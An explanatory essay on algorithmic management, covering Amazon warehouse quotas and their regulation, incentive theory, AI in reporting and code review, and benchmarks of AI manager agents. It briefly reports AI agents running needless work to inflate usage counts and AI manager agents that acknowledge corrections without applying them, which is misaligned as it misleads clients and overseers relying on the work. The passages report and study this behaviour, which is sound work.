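Amazon also denies having "fixed quotas". In 2020 it told members of Congress that it did not use quotas. In a later letter it described targets set at the 25th percentile, which Senator Warren's office (2020) called quotas under another name. The word matters because American states now regulate quotas. Amazon's statement is accurate in that the target moves, but the difference matters little to a worker who can lose a job for falling too far behind it.

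California passed the first state law on warehouse quotas in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed. These laws require large warehouses to tell workers what their quotas are and what happens if they miss them. In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas.

Connecticut went further with a law that took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, a guide from the employment law firm Littler. The law applies to employers with 250 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It bars quotas that interfere with meal breaks or toilet visits, including walking time. It also bars standards that measure total output over less than a working day or rest solely on ranking workers against each other, two limits that no earlier state law had.

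The ban on ranking seems aimed at rules like Amazon's on the slowest 5%, but the word "solely" leaves a possible loophole. A firm that warns people only if they are in the slowest 5% and also below half the target could argue that it uses more than a ranking. At the law's ceremonial signing, Governor Ned Lamont said that the boss in a modern warehouse was probably an algorithm, as WSHU reported in *Lamont signs warehouse worker protection law* (2026). Amazon's procedures suggest that its warehouse workers have both an algorithm and a human as bosses.

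Rhode Island's governor signed a disclosure law in June 2026 (Rhode Island Legislature, *Warehouse employee protection bill signed into law*, 2026), bringing the number of states with such laws to seven. Illinois's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, and a federal bill has stalled. Employers object to Connecticut's version in particular. Freedman (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted that it would drive warehouse operators out of the state.

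European law treats worker monitoring first as a privacy issue. In December 2023, France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million, partly over three signals from workers' scanners. According to *Employee monitoring*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, one signal flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last, another flagged ten minutes without a scan, and a third flagged shorter gaps. Amazon said it would turn off the fast-scan signal and raise the idle threshold to 30 minutes, SecurityWeek reported.

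In December 2025 France's highest administrative court ruled that all three of Amazon's signals were lawful and cut its fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land. The court reasoned that the fast-scan signal served to catch handling errors and did not push anyone to work faster. It upheld the objection to storage because employers must justify how long they keep monitoring data, and Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days.

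By 2024 Amazon had also loosened its American definition of idle time. It told the Senate committee that "unknown idle time" starts to count when a worker has been logged off for a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. Time off task now begins only after an hour of unknown idle time. Amazon kept the weekly comparison and the slowest 5% criterion.

### The multitask problem

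Scanners record only part of warehouse work. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* lists moving bins to the picking areas, checking for process errors and training new employees among the tasks that scanners could not fully capture at Amazon's French sites. A manager can assign someone to train recruits for a day and record it, but nobody records the ten minutes an experienced packer spends showing a struggling newcomer a better way to fold a box.

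The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this difficulty in 1991. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus on a measured task encourages the employee to work harder, but it also means the employee gives up bonus pay by spending time on anything else. If the neglected work is valuable enough, the employer does better with a small bonus or a plain salary, even for work that it can measure perfectly. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

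Suppose a worker has eight hours. Measured work, such as packing, is worth 10 an hour to the firm. Helping colleagues is worth 15 an hour for the first two hours and nothing after that, because nobody needs more help. The firm gains most when the worker spends two hours helping and six packing. The table compares this with the results under three pay schemes.

| Pay and resulting day | Hours packing | Hours helping | Value of packing | Value of help | Total |
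|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible day | 6 | 2 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Bonus on packing alone | 8 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Plain salary, one packing hour lost to idling | 5 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Large bonus on hours of help | 0 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

With a bonus on packing, the worker spends all eight hours packing, and the value of the day's work falls by a ninth, from 90 to 80. But measured output rises from 60 to 80, so a head office that looked only at the dashboard would conclude that the bonus had raised productivity by a third.

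The third row shows the break-even point, where the firm loses one hour of packing a day under a plain salary and is exactly as well off as with the bonus. If people on a salary idle longer, the bonus is the better choice despite its side effect. Holmström and Milgrom's argument therefore depends on how much people slack and how much the unmeasured work is worth, and both vary from job to job.

Amazon relies more on the threat of a warning than on a bonus, but a ranking works in the same way. If 20 such workers do one job and one of them spends two hours helping while the others pack all day, the helper packs a quarter less than everyone else. A computer that ranks packing rates would put the helper last, although the helper's day is worth 90 to the firm and everyone else's is worth 80.

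The manager's review could help here. A manager who saw the worker helping can exempt them, or record the two hours as training so that they are left out of the rate. But the manager has to be on the floor often enough to see it, and free to act on it. A junior manager has the same problem as the packer if her superiors count audits and packages but don't measure her judgement about whom to exempt.

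Firms can also add measures. Amazon tracks errors because someone under pressure to scan quickly may scan carelessly, and in the French case it declared 43 quality indicators. Adding measures works fairly well for accuracy, since an error leaves a trace when an item turns up on the wrong shelf, but help between workers leaves much less of a trace.

Games can draw workers further towards the tasks that are measured. Many workstations show games in which a worker advances by working faster and can see how colleagues are doing. Amazon maintains that the games are voluntary and are not meant to make anyone work faster. But according to an internal audit tool that a manager showed the Senate committee, people who play have a 20% rise in productivity over time, compared with people who don't. That comparison doesn't prove that the games make people faster, since fast workers may enjoy them more.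 A worker in Canada told PressProgress that people mostly left the games on the start screen.

### How common such software is

Amazon is an extreme case, and an OECD survey gives a broader picture. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The researchers asked about fifteen kinds of tool, which they sorted into those that instruct workers (such as allocating shifts or tasks), those that monitor them (such as tracking speed or location) and those that evaluate them (such as setting targets or penalising poor work).

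The OECD's results summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives these shares of managers whose firms provide at least one tool of each kind.

| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries, average | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

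European firms are about half as likely to use software for evaluating people as for instructing them. Across all six countries, 23% use it to reward good performance and 14% to penalise poor performance. Firms seem to hesitate most over decisions that can reduce somebody's pay or lead to their dismissal, although law and staff resistance may explain part of this.

The totals need careful interpretation because the OECD counts software that only collects data on workers, and few of the tools need to involve AI. More than three-quarters of American managers reported that their firms had at least ten of the fifteen tools, a share so high that some of them may have counted any software related to the task. The differences between functions in Europe and Japan are probably more reliable than the American figures.

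About 60% of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions. They attributed this to more information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

Yet nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools had at least one worry about them. The most common were unclear responsibility for wrong decisions (28%), logic that managers could not follow (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). These worries are reasonable given the idle-time case, where a worker might blame the software, the manager or the 30-minute rule. More managers reported a growing need for analytical skills (60%) than for social skills such as empathy and resolving conflicts (32%). The survey covered only managers, who may like having more information about their staff even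 when the staff would rather not supply it.

### Whether language models can measure the rest

Scanners don't record workers helping each other, because that happens in words and gestures. Language models might detect some of this help in messages and call transcripts, and the OECD's list already includes tools that monitor the content or tone of conversations. In Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells survey software, described AI as very good at combining scattered data quickly. Caitlin Collins of Betterworks, which sells performance software, suggested watching from week to week for signs such as an employee collaborating less with other teams.

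Both work for companies with something to sell, and both describe gathering information. Judging what that information means for a particular person is harder. Collins herself would ask whether the team had too many assignments before deciding that someone had lost interest. Granger thought a manager added more by spending an hour discussing the comments with the team than by matching the comments to other data.

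The last row of the worked example shows what can go wrong when help is measured. Suppose a language model logs the hours that each person spends helping, and the firm pays more for a logged hour of help than for an hour of packing. The worker now helps all day, and the day is worth 30, much less than if the firm ignored help altogether. To avoid this, the model would have to estimate the value of each hour of help and detect that the third was worth nothing, which is far harder than recognising help in a transcript.

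In 2026, Amazon wanted more than 80% of its software developers to use AI tools every week, and an internal leaderboard ranked them by how much they used. Roytburg (2026), relaying a Financial Times report in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, wrote that some ran AI on trivial tasks to raise their count of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Others had AI agents do unnecessary work on computers that Amazon had to pay for. Amazon scrapped the leaderboard and said that it had never been a formal or approved tool. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta's equivalent lasted only days after it became public.

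A token count is a crude measure, and a model that read the engineers' work would be harder to game. But the same technology also makes cheating easier. A warehouse worker who wants a higher count has to move real parcels, because each scan corresponds to an item that must turn up somewhere. If a firm scored helpfulness from text, an office worker could have an agent write thoughtful messages to colleagues, or long comments on their documents, in bulk while doing something else.

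Managers can game measures as well. During Amazon's tests of the staffing software whose recommendations managers overrode, some warehouses "hid" working hours by editing time records, according to internal documents described in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. Amazon planned stricter controls partly because it could not otherwise measure the algorithm's accuracy. It said that managers still made the final decision, that the problems were not widespread, and that the tests covered only a few American sites. Even so, a firm that trains or judges its software on these records will be relying on hours that managers have altered.

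Some new measures hold up better. Amazon replaced raw token totals with a count of engineers who regularly use AI to produce useful code. A firm can check claims about code because it either works or doesn't, and other people use it. The same approach could suit a support team whose messages lead to a solved or unsolved customer problem. It suits mentoring badly, because the benefit may show up months later in someone else's work. In France, a firm that kept messages long enough to look for that benefit would also have to justify storing them.

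Another option is to measure work without attaching rewards or threats. The multitask problem comes from those incentives, so a measure that managers use only to decide what to ask about should distort work less. Amazon tried something close to this in an October 2026 memo to its engineers, reported in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). Its leaders called measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", but kept them because they had matched the results that mattered. Managers were to look at the lowest tenth of teams to find out why AI was not helping them, and at the highest tenth to check that heavy use led to more finished work. The leaders said that engineers who could explain why the tools did not help would be showing good judgement.

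The link between AI use and results may not last now that engineers know they are being watched, and the better teams may have taken up AI first. The leaders also described these numbers as an appropriate way for engineers to think about their careers, which gives engineers a good reason to keep their counts up, whatever their managers intend to do with them.

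## Reporting and project tracking in finance and software teams

Scanners collect most of the figures that managers act on in an Amazon warehouse. In an office, the figures usually sit in several systems, and a middle manager has to combine them, work out what they mean and report to a superior. Some of these steps suit software much better than others.

### Five steps in a monthly report

Suppose a manufacturer has twelve plants and a financial controller, the manager who collects financial information from across the company for its senior executives. One plant budgeted €1,000,000 for materials in March because it planned to make 10,000 units with €100 of materials in each, but it spent €1,199,000.

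The controller first gathers this figure and those of the other plants, then reconciles them, which means checking that different records agree. If the ledger shows €1,199,000 and the purchasing system €1,175,000, she looks for the missing €24,000, which may be an invoice that one system booked in March and the other in April. Both steps pass the test for a quantifiable task, as do the totals in a weekly sales report.

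Next she drafts the report, a task language models can do quickly. In Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (2025), Edwige Sacco of the consultancy KPMG said that junior staff now need three hours instead of five to compile information about a client, review it and recommend what to do. Drafting meets most of the test's criteria, though two directors may disagree about whether a page is clear.

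The fourth step is to explain the deviation of €199,000. The plant made 11,000 units and paid €109 for the materials in each. The 1,000 extra units account for €100,000 of the overrun at the planned price, and the extra €9 on all 11,000 units for the other €99,000. Software can do this calculation instantly, but the result doesn't show why the price rose. The supplier may have raised its prices for good, or the plant may have placed rush orders while its planner was off sick. A lasting price rise will raise costs again in April, while the rush orders probably won't. As with the fall in northern sales in the earlier example, someone at the plant may know the reason although no system records it.

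Last, the controller decides what her superiors need to hear. A rule such as "report every deviation above 5%" would pass the test, but it would leave out a 2% slip at a plant whose best engineer has just resigned. Her choices are also hard to evaluate, because an item she wrongly left out may not be discovered for a year. A fixed rule does remove the temptation to leave out news that reflects badly on the person reporting.

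| Step | Inputs recorded? | Goal written in advance? | Result can be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reconciling them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting | Yes | Mostly | Partly, by readers' judgement |
| Explaining a deviation | The arithmetic yes, the cause often not | Yes | Sometimes, months later |
| Deciding what superiors need to hear | Only in part | Only as a crude rule | Rarely |

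For a status update on a software project, a tracker can list the finished tasks, but the team lead has to explain why a feature is late and decide whether to warn the head of product yet.

### When firms automate reporting and budgeting

If software takes over the routine steps, a controller might use the spare time for more valuable work, or might have little else to do. Van Doorn, Georgakakis and Oehmichen (2022), in *Opportunity or Threat?*, tested both possibilities by surveying German, Swiss and Austrian firms at four points in time. The respondents were senior financial controllers in medium and large companies, according to Yokoi (2023), a researcher at the business school IMD. The study measured controllers' importance to the firm by how much they took part in making strategy.

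On average, controllers became more involved in strategy when their firms automated reporting, and less involved when they automated budgeting. But both effects depended on how long a controller had held the job.

| Task automated | Newer controllers | Long-serving controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | More involved in strategy | Less involved |
| Budgeting | Less involved | More involved, or at least less displaced |

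Reporting follows clear rules and presents the same information in the same way each time, so software can take over nearly all of it. Both groups of controllers gained time, and Yokoi suggests that the newer ones found it easier to use that time for something else because they had a less fixed idea of the job.

Budgeting requires judgement about an uncertain future and a largely tacit feel for what senior leaders want, so software could do only part of it. Controllers who had been through many budget rounds could see where they were still needed, while newer ones presumably spent their time finding out. The researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies describes the result for long-serving controllers more cautiously than Yokoi does, as less displacement rather than a gain.

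Negotiation probably adds to the difference, although the researchers' explanation doesn't depend on it. A department head who expects a cut may ask for 10% more than she needs, and an experienced controller knows who does this. Software could detect padding by comparing past requests with past spending, but department heads who knew this would have a reason to spend everything they received. A budget also works better if the people who must keep to it have agreed to it, and producing a forecast doesn't secure their agreement.

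The European Accounting Association's *Sophisticated information systems and controller involvement in strategy development* describes a survey of the German Mittelstand, the country's small and mid-sized firms, many of them family-owned. Controllers at firms with more sophisticated accounting systems were more involved in strategy, mainly because they had better information and analysis and less because they had saved time. This is some evidence against the idea that automation helps by freeing time, but the finding is a correlation, and firms that already listen to their controllers may also buy them better systems.

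Both studies surveyed controllers who were still in their jobs, so neither shows whether automation reduced the number of controllers. Van Doorn and colleagues collected their data before language models could draft a budget commentary. They expected long-serving controllers to keep their influence because automated systems weren't yet sophisticated enough for complex tasks, but that protection may weaken as the systems improve.

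### Developers who ask each other for less help

Most office coordination leaves no complete record, but the website GitHub records almost everything programmers do when they work together there. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used these records to study what happened when programmers got GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as they type.

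The study concerns open-source software, which anyone may use and change. The maintainers who look after each project do some managerial work. They sort through problems that users report, assign them to people, and review pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Hoffmann and colleagues counted these tasks as project management, and writing and submitting code as coding.

Hoffmann and colleagues studied Copilot's effects using a rule that GitHub set when it released the tool to the public in June 2022. Most people had to pay $10 a month, but maintainers of top projects got it free if their project ranked above a cut-off on a secret internal list. Developers did not know how GitHub calculated the ranking and learned whether they qualified only when they applied. Projects just above and just below the cut-off should therefore be alike in most ways, so a jump in behaviour at that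 point is probably due to free access. This method avoids comparing programmers who chose Copilot with those who didn't, which would have been misleading because keen programmers may adopt new tools first.

The first-year sample contained 50,032 maintainers, and the researchers followed activity for two years, until July 2024. Near the cut-off, free access raised coding's share of a developer's activity by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44%, and lowered project management's share by 10 points, from about 40%. The shift was larger among less able developers, judged by measures such as experience on the site and number of followers. It peaked in the third quarter after the launch, then settled at between a quarter and a third of its peak.

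Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers needed less help from each other. Someone stuck on a problem could ask Copilot instead of posting a question for others to discuss. Developers with free access asked fewer people to review their code, assigned fewer problems to others and worked on projects with far fewer collaborators. They also closed problems faster. This fits Garicano's model of the firm.

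The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, which is hard to believe. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 percentage points. Even if each of these extra users had gone from doing only project management to doing none, the average share of project management would have fallen by only 6 points, but the measured fall was 10. So Copilot must have affected people who did not use it, or something else must differ at the cut-off. The first is possible, since GitHub ranked whole projects and a maintainer whose teammates use Copilot would receive fewer questions.

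The study is also weak evidence about middle managers, because maintainers of open-source projects often work as volunteers and do not decide anyone's pay or promotion. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar results for developers who used a company email address, but they measured only work on public projects. At least 45% of Copilot use took place in weeks when the developer did nothing public. The version of Copilot they studied, based on OpenAI's GPT-3 series, completed code but could not take on a whole task as later agents do.

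Hoffmann told Harvard Business Review that AI would flatten corporate hierarchies and let firms employ fewer middle managers, though he did not claim it could replace reporting lines altogether. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the study did not measure how many managers any firm employed. The magazine also reported that half of the developers used Copilot, while the paper gives 16% for the first year.

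### Twice the output, twice the reviewing

A company where nearly everyone uses AI is a better place to look for changes in coordination. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

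The company met its target in the tenth month. Each active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The changes also got larger, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting up their work. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI, but they cannot say how much AI contributed to the rest, which came in early 2026 for users and non-users alike.

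The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times because more developers were active, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The next table applies the researchers' percentages to a company that starts with 100 pull requests a month and 10 reviewers.

| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 10 | 21 |
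| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, roughly four a month in this example, which suggests that careful reviewing was already close to its limit. To handle the extra work, each reviewer approved twice as many changes without comment, and teams relied more on software. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

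Copilot lowered the amount of reviewing that Hoffmann's maintainers did, while AI at this company first shifted coordination work into reviewing and doubled the reviewing load. The results probably differ because of how many people had the tools. A developer who is the only one using AI asks her colleagues for less help, but when everybody uses it, they also send each other much more work to check. The company then reduced the load by letting many changes skip human review. Changes that still got a careful human review remained slower than before the surge, with the slowest tenth taking at least 73 hours in 2026, against about 63 earlier.

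Garicano's formula for the span of control can take reviewing into account. In the earlier example, each worker's questions took up an eighth of a manager's week, so the manager could handle eight workers. Suppose that each worker also produces five pieces of work a week and that the manager spends 1% of a week, or 24 minutes, checking each. The span is then

n = 1 / (0.125 + 0.05) ≈ 5.7.

If AI halves the questions and doubles the output, the span becomes 1 / (0.0625 + 0.10) ≈ 6.2 people per manager, so the firm needs almost as many managers as before. If software also does all the checking, the span rises to 16. Whether AI lets one manager lead many more people therefore depends heavily on whether the firm can trust work that no person has checked.

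He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss defects that surface slowly and working code that nobody at the company understands. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools. The gain from AI in its older code was small and statistically insignificant.

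The 42 managers at the company also submitted about 86% more pull requests once they began using AI, compared with 27% to 42% more for the engineers below them. The researchers think that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more, and a large percentage rise is easier from a low starting point. The records leave out meetings, mentoring and design work, so they can't show whether these managers supervised less, or less well, in order to write code.

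The target was a small example of automated reporting. Software could count merged pull requests every month without help, and the count passed every part of the test. It showed the technology chief that output had doubled, but not that people were examining a much smaller share of the code. A manager who reviewed code every day might have mentioned this in conversation. The company could also have added the share of changes with a human comment to its monthly figures, as He and colleagues recommend, but someone would have had to think of doing so.

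### Grading the finished document

Many of the documents that managers produce can be graded directly. OpenAI built a benchmark for this, *GDPval*, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, set by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task comes with any files needed and might ask for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a report. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared an AI model's document with a human expert's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

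Several of the occupations on OpenAI's list are managerial, including financial managers, sales managers, general and operations managers, and first-line supervisors of sales workers. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons across all occupations. Gizmodo reported that models did particularly well on the tasks of sales managers, software developers and some kinds of clerk.

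Scores have risen quickly since then. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that the win rate against professionals had reached 70.9% by December 2025. LLM Reference's *GDPval*, a page that tracks benchmark scores, lists 84.9% as of April 2026, a figure from OpenAI's launch materials. Both figures are averages over all 44 occupations, so they don't show whether scores on managers' tasks rose as much.

The most recent results come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a variant that ranks models against each other. It gives Claude Opus 5.5 an Elo rating of 1866, Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the three are practically level. The ratings don't show how often any of them would beat a professional.

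A high win rate saves less time than it seems to, because somebody still has to read the document. The professionals in GDPval needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected time if a professional lets the model try once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

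model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand.

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and won 39% of the time. Including 109 minutes to check each result and 404 minutes to redo each task it lost, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. With a win rate of 84.9% and the other figures unchanged, the average falls to about 175 minutes, more than 60% of which is checking. Even a model that always won would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast. He and colleagues found the same bottleneck in code review, though checking should get quicker as people learn which mistakes to expect.

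GDPval also covers only some of the steps in producing a report. A professional has already gathered the files and written down what the document should contain, so the benchmark mostly tests drafting and calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge. When they cut the prompts to less than half their length, omitting details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

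Newer models are probably better at this, especially agents that can search a firm's files and messages before writing. But comparing documents is a poor way to test whether they are. The research group Epoch AI explains that a grader sees the task and the two documents but has no contact with the people the documents are about. If two reports on the twelve plants both blame the overrun on temporary rush orders, the grader might prefer the one with better charts, even though the plant manager could have told either author by phone that the higher price was permanent.

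## A manager agent on simulated projects

OpenAI's benchmark grades finished documents, but someone first has to decide what work a document needs, who should do it and in what order, and then make sure it gets done. A manager agent is an AI agent that does this by splitting up the work, assigning it to people or other agents and tracking its progress. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) described the job mathematically and had GPT-5 attempt it on 20 simulated projects.

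### A project as a partially observable stochastic game

Suppose a firm needs a brochure for a trade fair on Friday. A writing agent drafts the text, a lawyer called Tom checks it, a photographer called Ana takes the pictures, and a design agent lays everything out. Masters and colleagues describe such a project at any moment by its state, which has five parts.

| Part of the state | In the brochure project |
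|---|---|
| The graph of tasks and the dependencies between them | Layout cannot start before the pictures and the checked text exist |
| The workers, with their skills, availability and cost | Tom is free until Wednesday |
| All messages | Tom's question about a product claim |
| The work produced so far | The draft text |
| The client's preferences | Speed matters most, until a rival is sued over its brochure |

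At each step, the manager agent can inspect a task or read messages about it. It can add, remove, split or link tasks in the graph. It can also assign a task to a worker or send someone a message. The workers act too, and the project moves to a new state.

The technical name for this model is a partially observable stochastic game. It is a game because several players act, each with their own aims. It is stochastic because chance affects what happens next, such as whether Ana needs one day or two. It is partially observable because each player sees only part of the state. The manager agent sees the task graph and the messages, but may not see what the client really wants or what a worker has actually done.

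All of this matters even for a small decision. The task list shows that the legal check is assigned to Tom, but not whether he has started. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he hasn't. If he hasn't, the brochure will miss the fair, at a cost of €2,000, unless an outside lawyer takes over for €300. Asking Tom takes €50 worth of time.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0.3 × 2,000 = €600 |
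| Hire the outside lawyer now | €300 |
| Ask Tom, if he always tells the truth | 50 + 0.3 × 300 = €140 |
| Ask Tom, if he hides a late start half the time | 50 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 2,000) = €395 |

Asking is the best choice if Tom is honest. If he hides a late start more than about 31% of the time, the agent should pay the other lawyer without asking. Tom may have a reason to hide it, because each worker in the model has a separate reward and he might care more about his own record of finished tasks than about the brochure.

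The agent's best choice therefore depends on how Tom behaves, and Tom's may depend on what the agent does with his answers. Masters and colleagues treat a Nash equilibrium as the solution, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Among these they prefer one in which no player can do better without another doing worse. If everyone wants the same thing, the problem is purely cooperative. In their experiment, they let GPT-5 choose actions and scored the results, without calculating an equilibrium.

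### Twenty projects and three ways to manage them

The researchers built a simulator, MA-Gym, with 20 projects, including launching an airline route, running a marketing campaign, negotiating a contract and applying for a banking licence. The teams had AI workers and simulated human workers, some of whom joined or left partway through. Some clients changed priorities, for example from speed to quality and then to compliance with rules.

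GPT-5 managed each project in three ways, five times each. In the first, it read the starting plan and assigned all the tasks at once, each to the most suitable worker. In the second, it reasoned step by step and chose one action at a time. In the third, the simulator picked the type of action at random and GPT-5 only filled in the details. Each run had a limit of 100 actions.

Goal completion measures how much of the required work existed at the end. Each project had 10 to 25 deliverables worth different numbers of points, and a language model judged whether each was there. Constraint adherence measures how well the project followed the rules, with a score of zero for breaking a hard rule and lost points for breaking a softer rule, such as one requiring a sign-off. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

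| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 | Much shorter than step by step in 16 of 20 projects |
| Reasons step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 | 46.9 simulated hours |
| Acts at random | 0.135 | 0.432 | 2.7 simulated hours |

The random manager was fast only because its teams finished none of their tasks. It scored nearly as high for following rules as the manager that assigned everything at the start. People have few chances to break a rule in a project where little happens, so a middling score on this measure is weak evidence of good management. The step-by-step manager's score of 0.589 is a real but modest improvement.

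The ranking also depended on the kind of project. In projects with a lot to do, such as airline launches and marketing campaigns, assigning everything at the start raised goal completion by an average of 0.373 compared with reasoning step by step. In projects made up mainly of documents and audits, such as contract negotiation, the step-by-step manager scored higher on following the rules, 0.579 to 0.419.

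### Why more managing could make things worse

Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. They attribute much of the delay to dependencies, because a task that waits for a human holds up everything after it. They put the overhead of delegating at 25.8%.

The brochure shows how a sensible intervention can cause this. Suppose the text takes one hour, Tom's check four, Ana's pictures eight and the layout one. If the writing agent and Ana start together, the brochure is ready after nine hours. A careful manager might make Ana wait for Tom, so that she doesn't photograph a feature that he then cuts from the text. The brochure now takes 1 + 4 + 8 + 1 = 14 hours. Waiting makes a mistake less likely, but the project takes more than 50% longer, which is the same tradeoff the step-by-step manager made between rules and time.

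Over its 100 step-by-step runs, GPT-5 added 234 such links, while the older GPT-4.1 added 9. GPT-5 also split up tasks about 14 times as often, while GPT-4.1 spent more of its actions on messages and status checks. GPT-5 completed more of the goals, so planning helped more than messaging, but the two models scored about the same on following rules and dealing with the client.

Lost time doesn't fully explain the low goal completion. The step-by-step manager's teams finished 80% of their tasks but earned less than a third of the points. Some of those tasks were pieces that GPT-5 had split off from larger ones, and finishing them may have earned nothing unless somebody combined them into a scored deliverable.

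Coordination also takes time from the people or agents who do the work. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents with collective rewards, gives a simple way to count it. Suppose each link between two agents takes up 5% of the time of both. In a team of ten where everyone talks to everyone else, each agent has nine links and loses 45% of its time. If nine report to one manager, the average loss is only 9%, although the manager still loses 45%. This is a good argument for having a manager. The same model also limits what any manager can achieve. If 80% of a job can be divided among several agents, and coordination delays add at least 80% of the time one agent would need for the whole job, no team finishes sooner than that agent alone. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern from experiments, in which adding agents helped at first and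 then brought diminishing returns.

Assigning every task at the start is still management, since GPT-5 had to match workers to tasks by skill. The experiment compared assigning tasks once with managing throughout the project, and the results suggest that GPT-5's initial assignments helped more than what it did afterwards. A human manager might have intervened less often or at better moments, but the experiment didn't include one.

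### Manager agents in 2026

Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, and researchers have tested several of them as managers. Those tests used different tasks and scoring methods, so their results cannot be used to estimate how far a newer model would raise the 0.313 score.

Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena-Team*, gave twelve models the same pool of AI workers, so that differences in the results would come from the manager. The manager could read only text and only some of the files, which forced it to delegate. Its score was the share of tasks it got right multiplied by the average of four measures of how well it delegated. Claude Fable 5 came first. It got 74.4% of the tasks right, and its score was

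0.744 × (0.764 + 0.988 + 0.492 + 0.979) / 4 ≈ 0.60.

The low figure in the brackets, 0.492, is the share of the files the model opened to its workers that they used. No model reached 50%. In the brochure project, this would be like giving Ana the client's whole folder, contracts included, when she needs a list of products. The models also handled changes badly. When an updated file altered the right answer, a manager might acknowledge the correction in conversation and never put it into the finished work. Human project managers make that mistake too, but in either case a client who has been told that a new price is noted will expect to see it in the brochure.

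Simple rules also did well in a different setting. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI systems a stream of computing jobs to run on one machine with limited memory. On heavy loads, every system scored 13 to 23 points lower than when it handled the same jobs one by one. The researchers then tried different policies with one of the models, GLM-5.3. A fixed rule of running two jobs at a time came within four points of the best policy in which the model decided for itself. Advice on how to manage the queue led the model to accept more jobs on heavy loads and complete fewer of them successfully. But the jobs had no deadlines, priorities or dependencies, which removes most of the reasons to use judgement, and a fixed rule would probably do worse if some jobs had deadlines.

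The most realistic of these tests began with real people. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, managed two workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts in October 2026. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. The first stood on a folding phone stand that cost 180 pounds. The shop had five, but the agent bought only one. A day after the first lamp worked, the agent sent parts for more lamps to a technician 75 minutes away. About two-thirds of the money spent went to rides and a courier.

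The agent itself called or emailed about 60 times but got no usable quote, partly because its phone and email tools worked badly. Every fact it could act on came from the workers' visits and calls. These facts, such as which shop had stands and who could wire a light, are the local information Hayek thought only the person on the spot would have.

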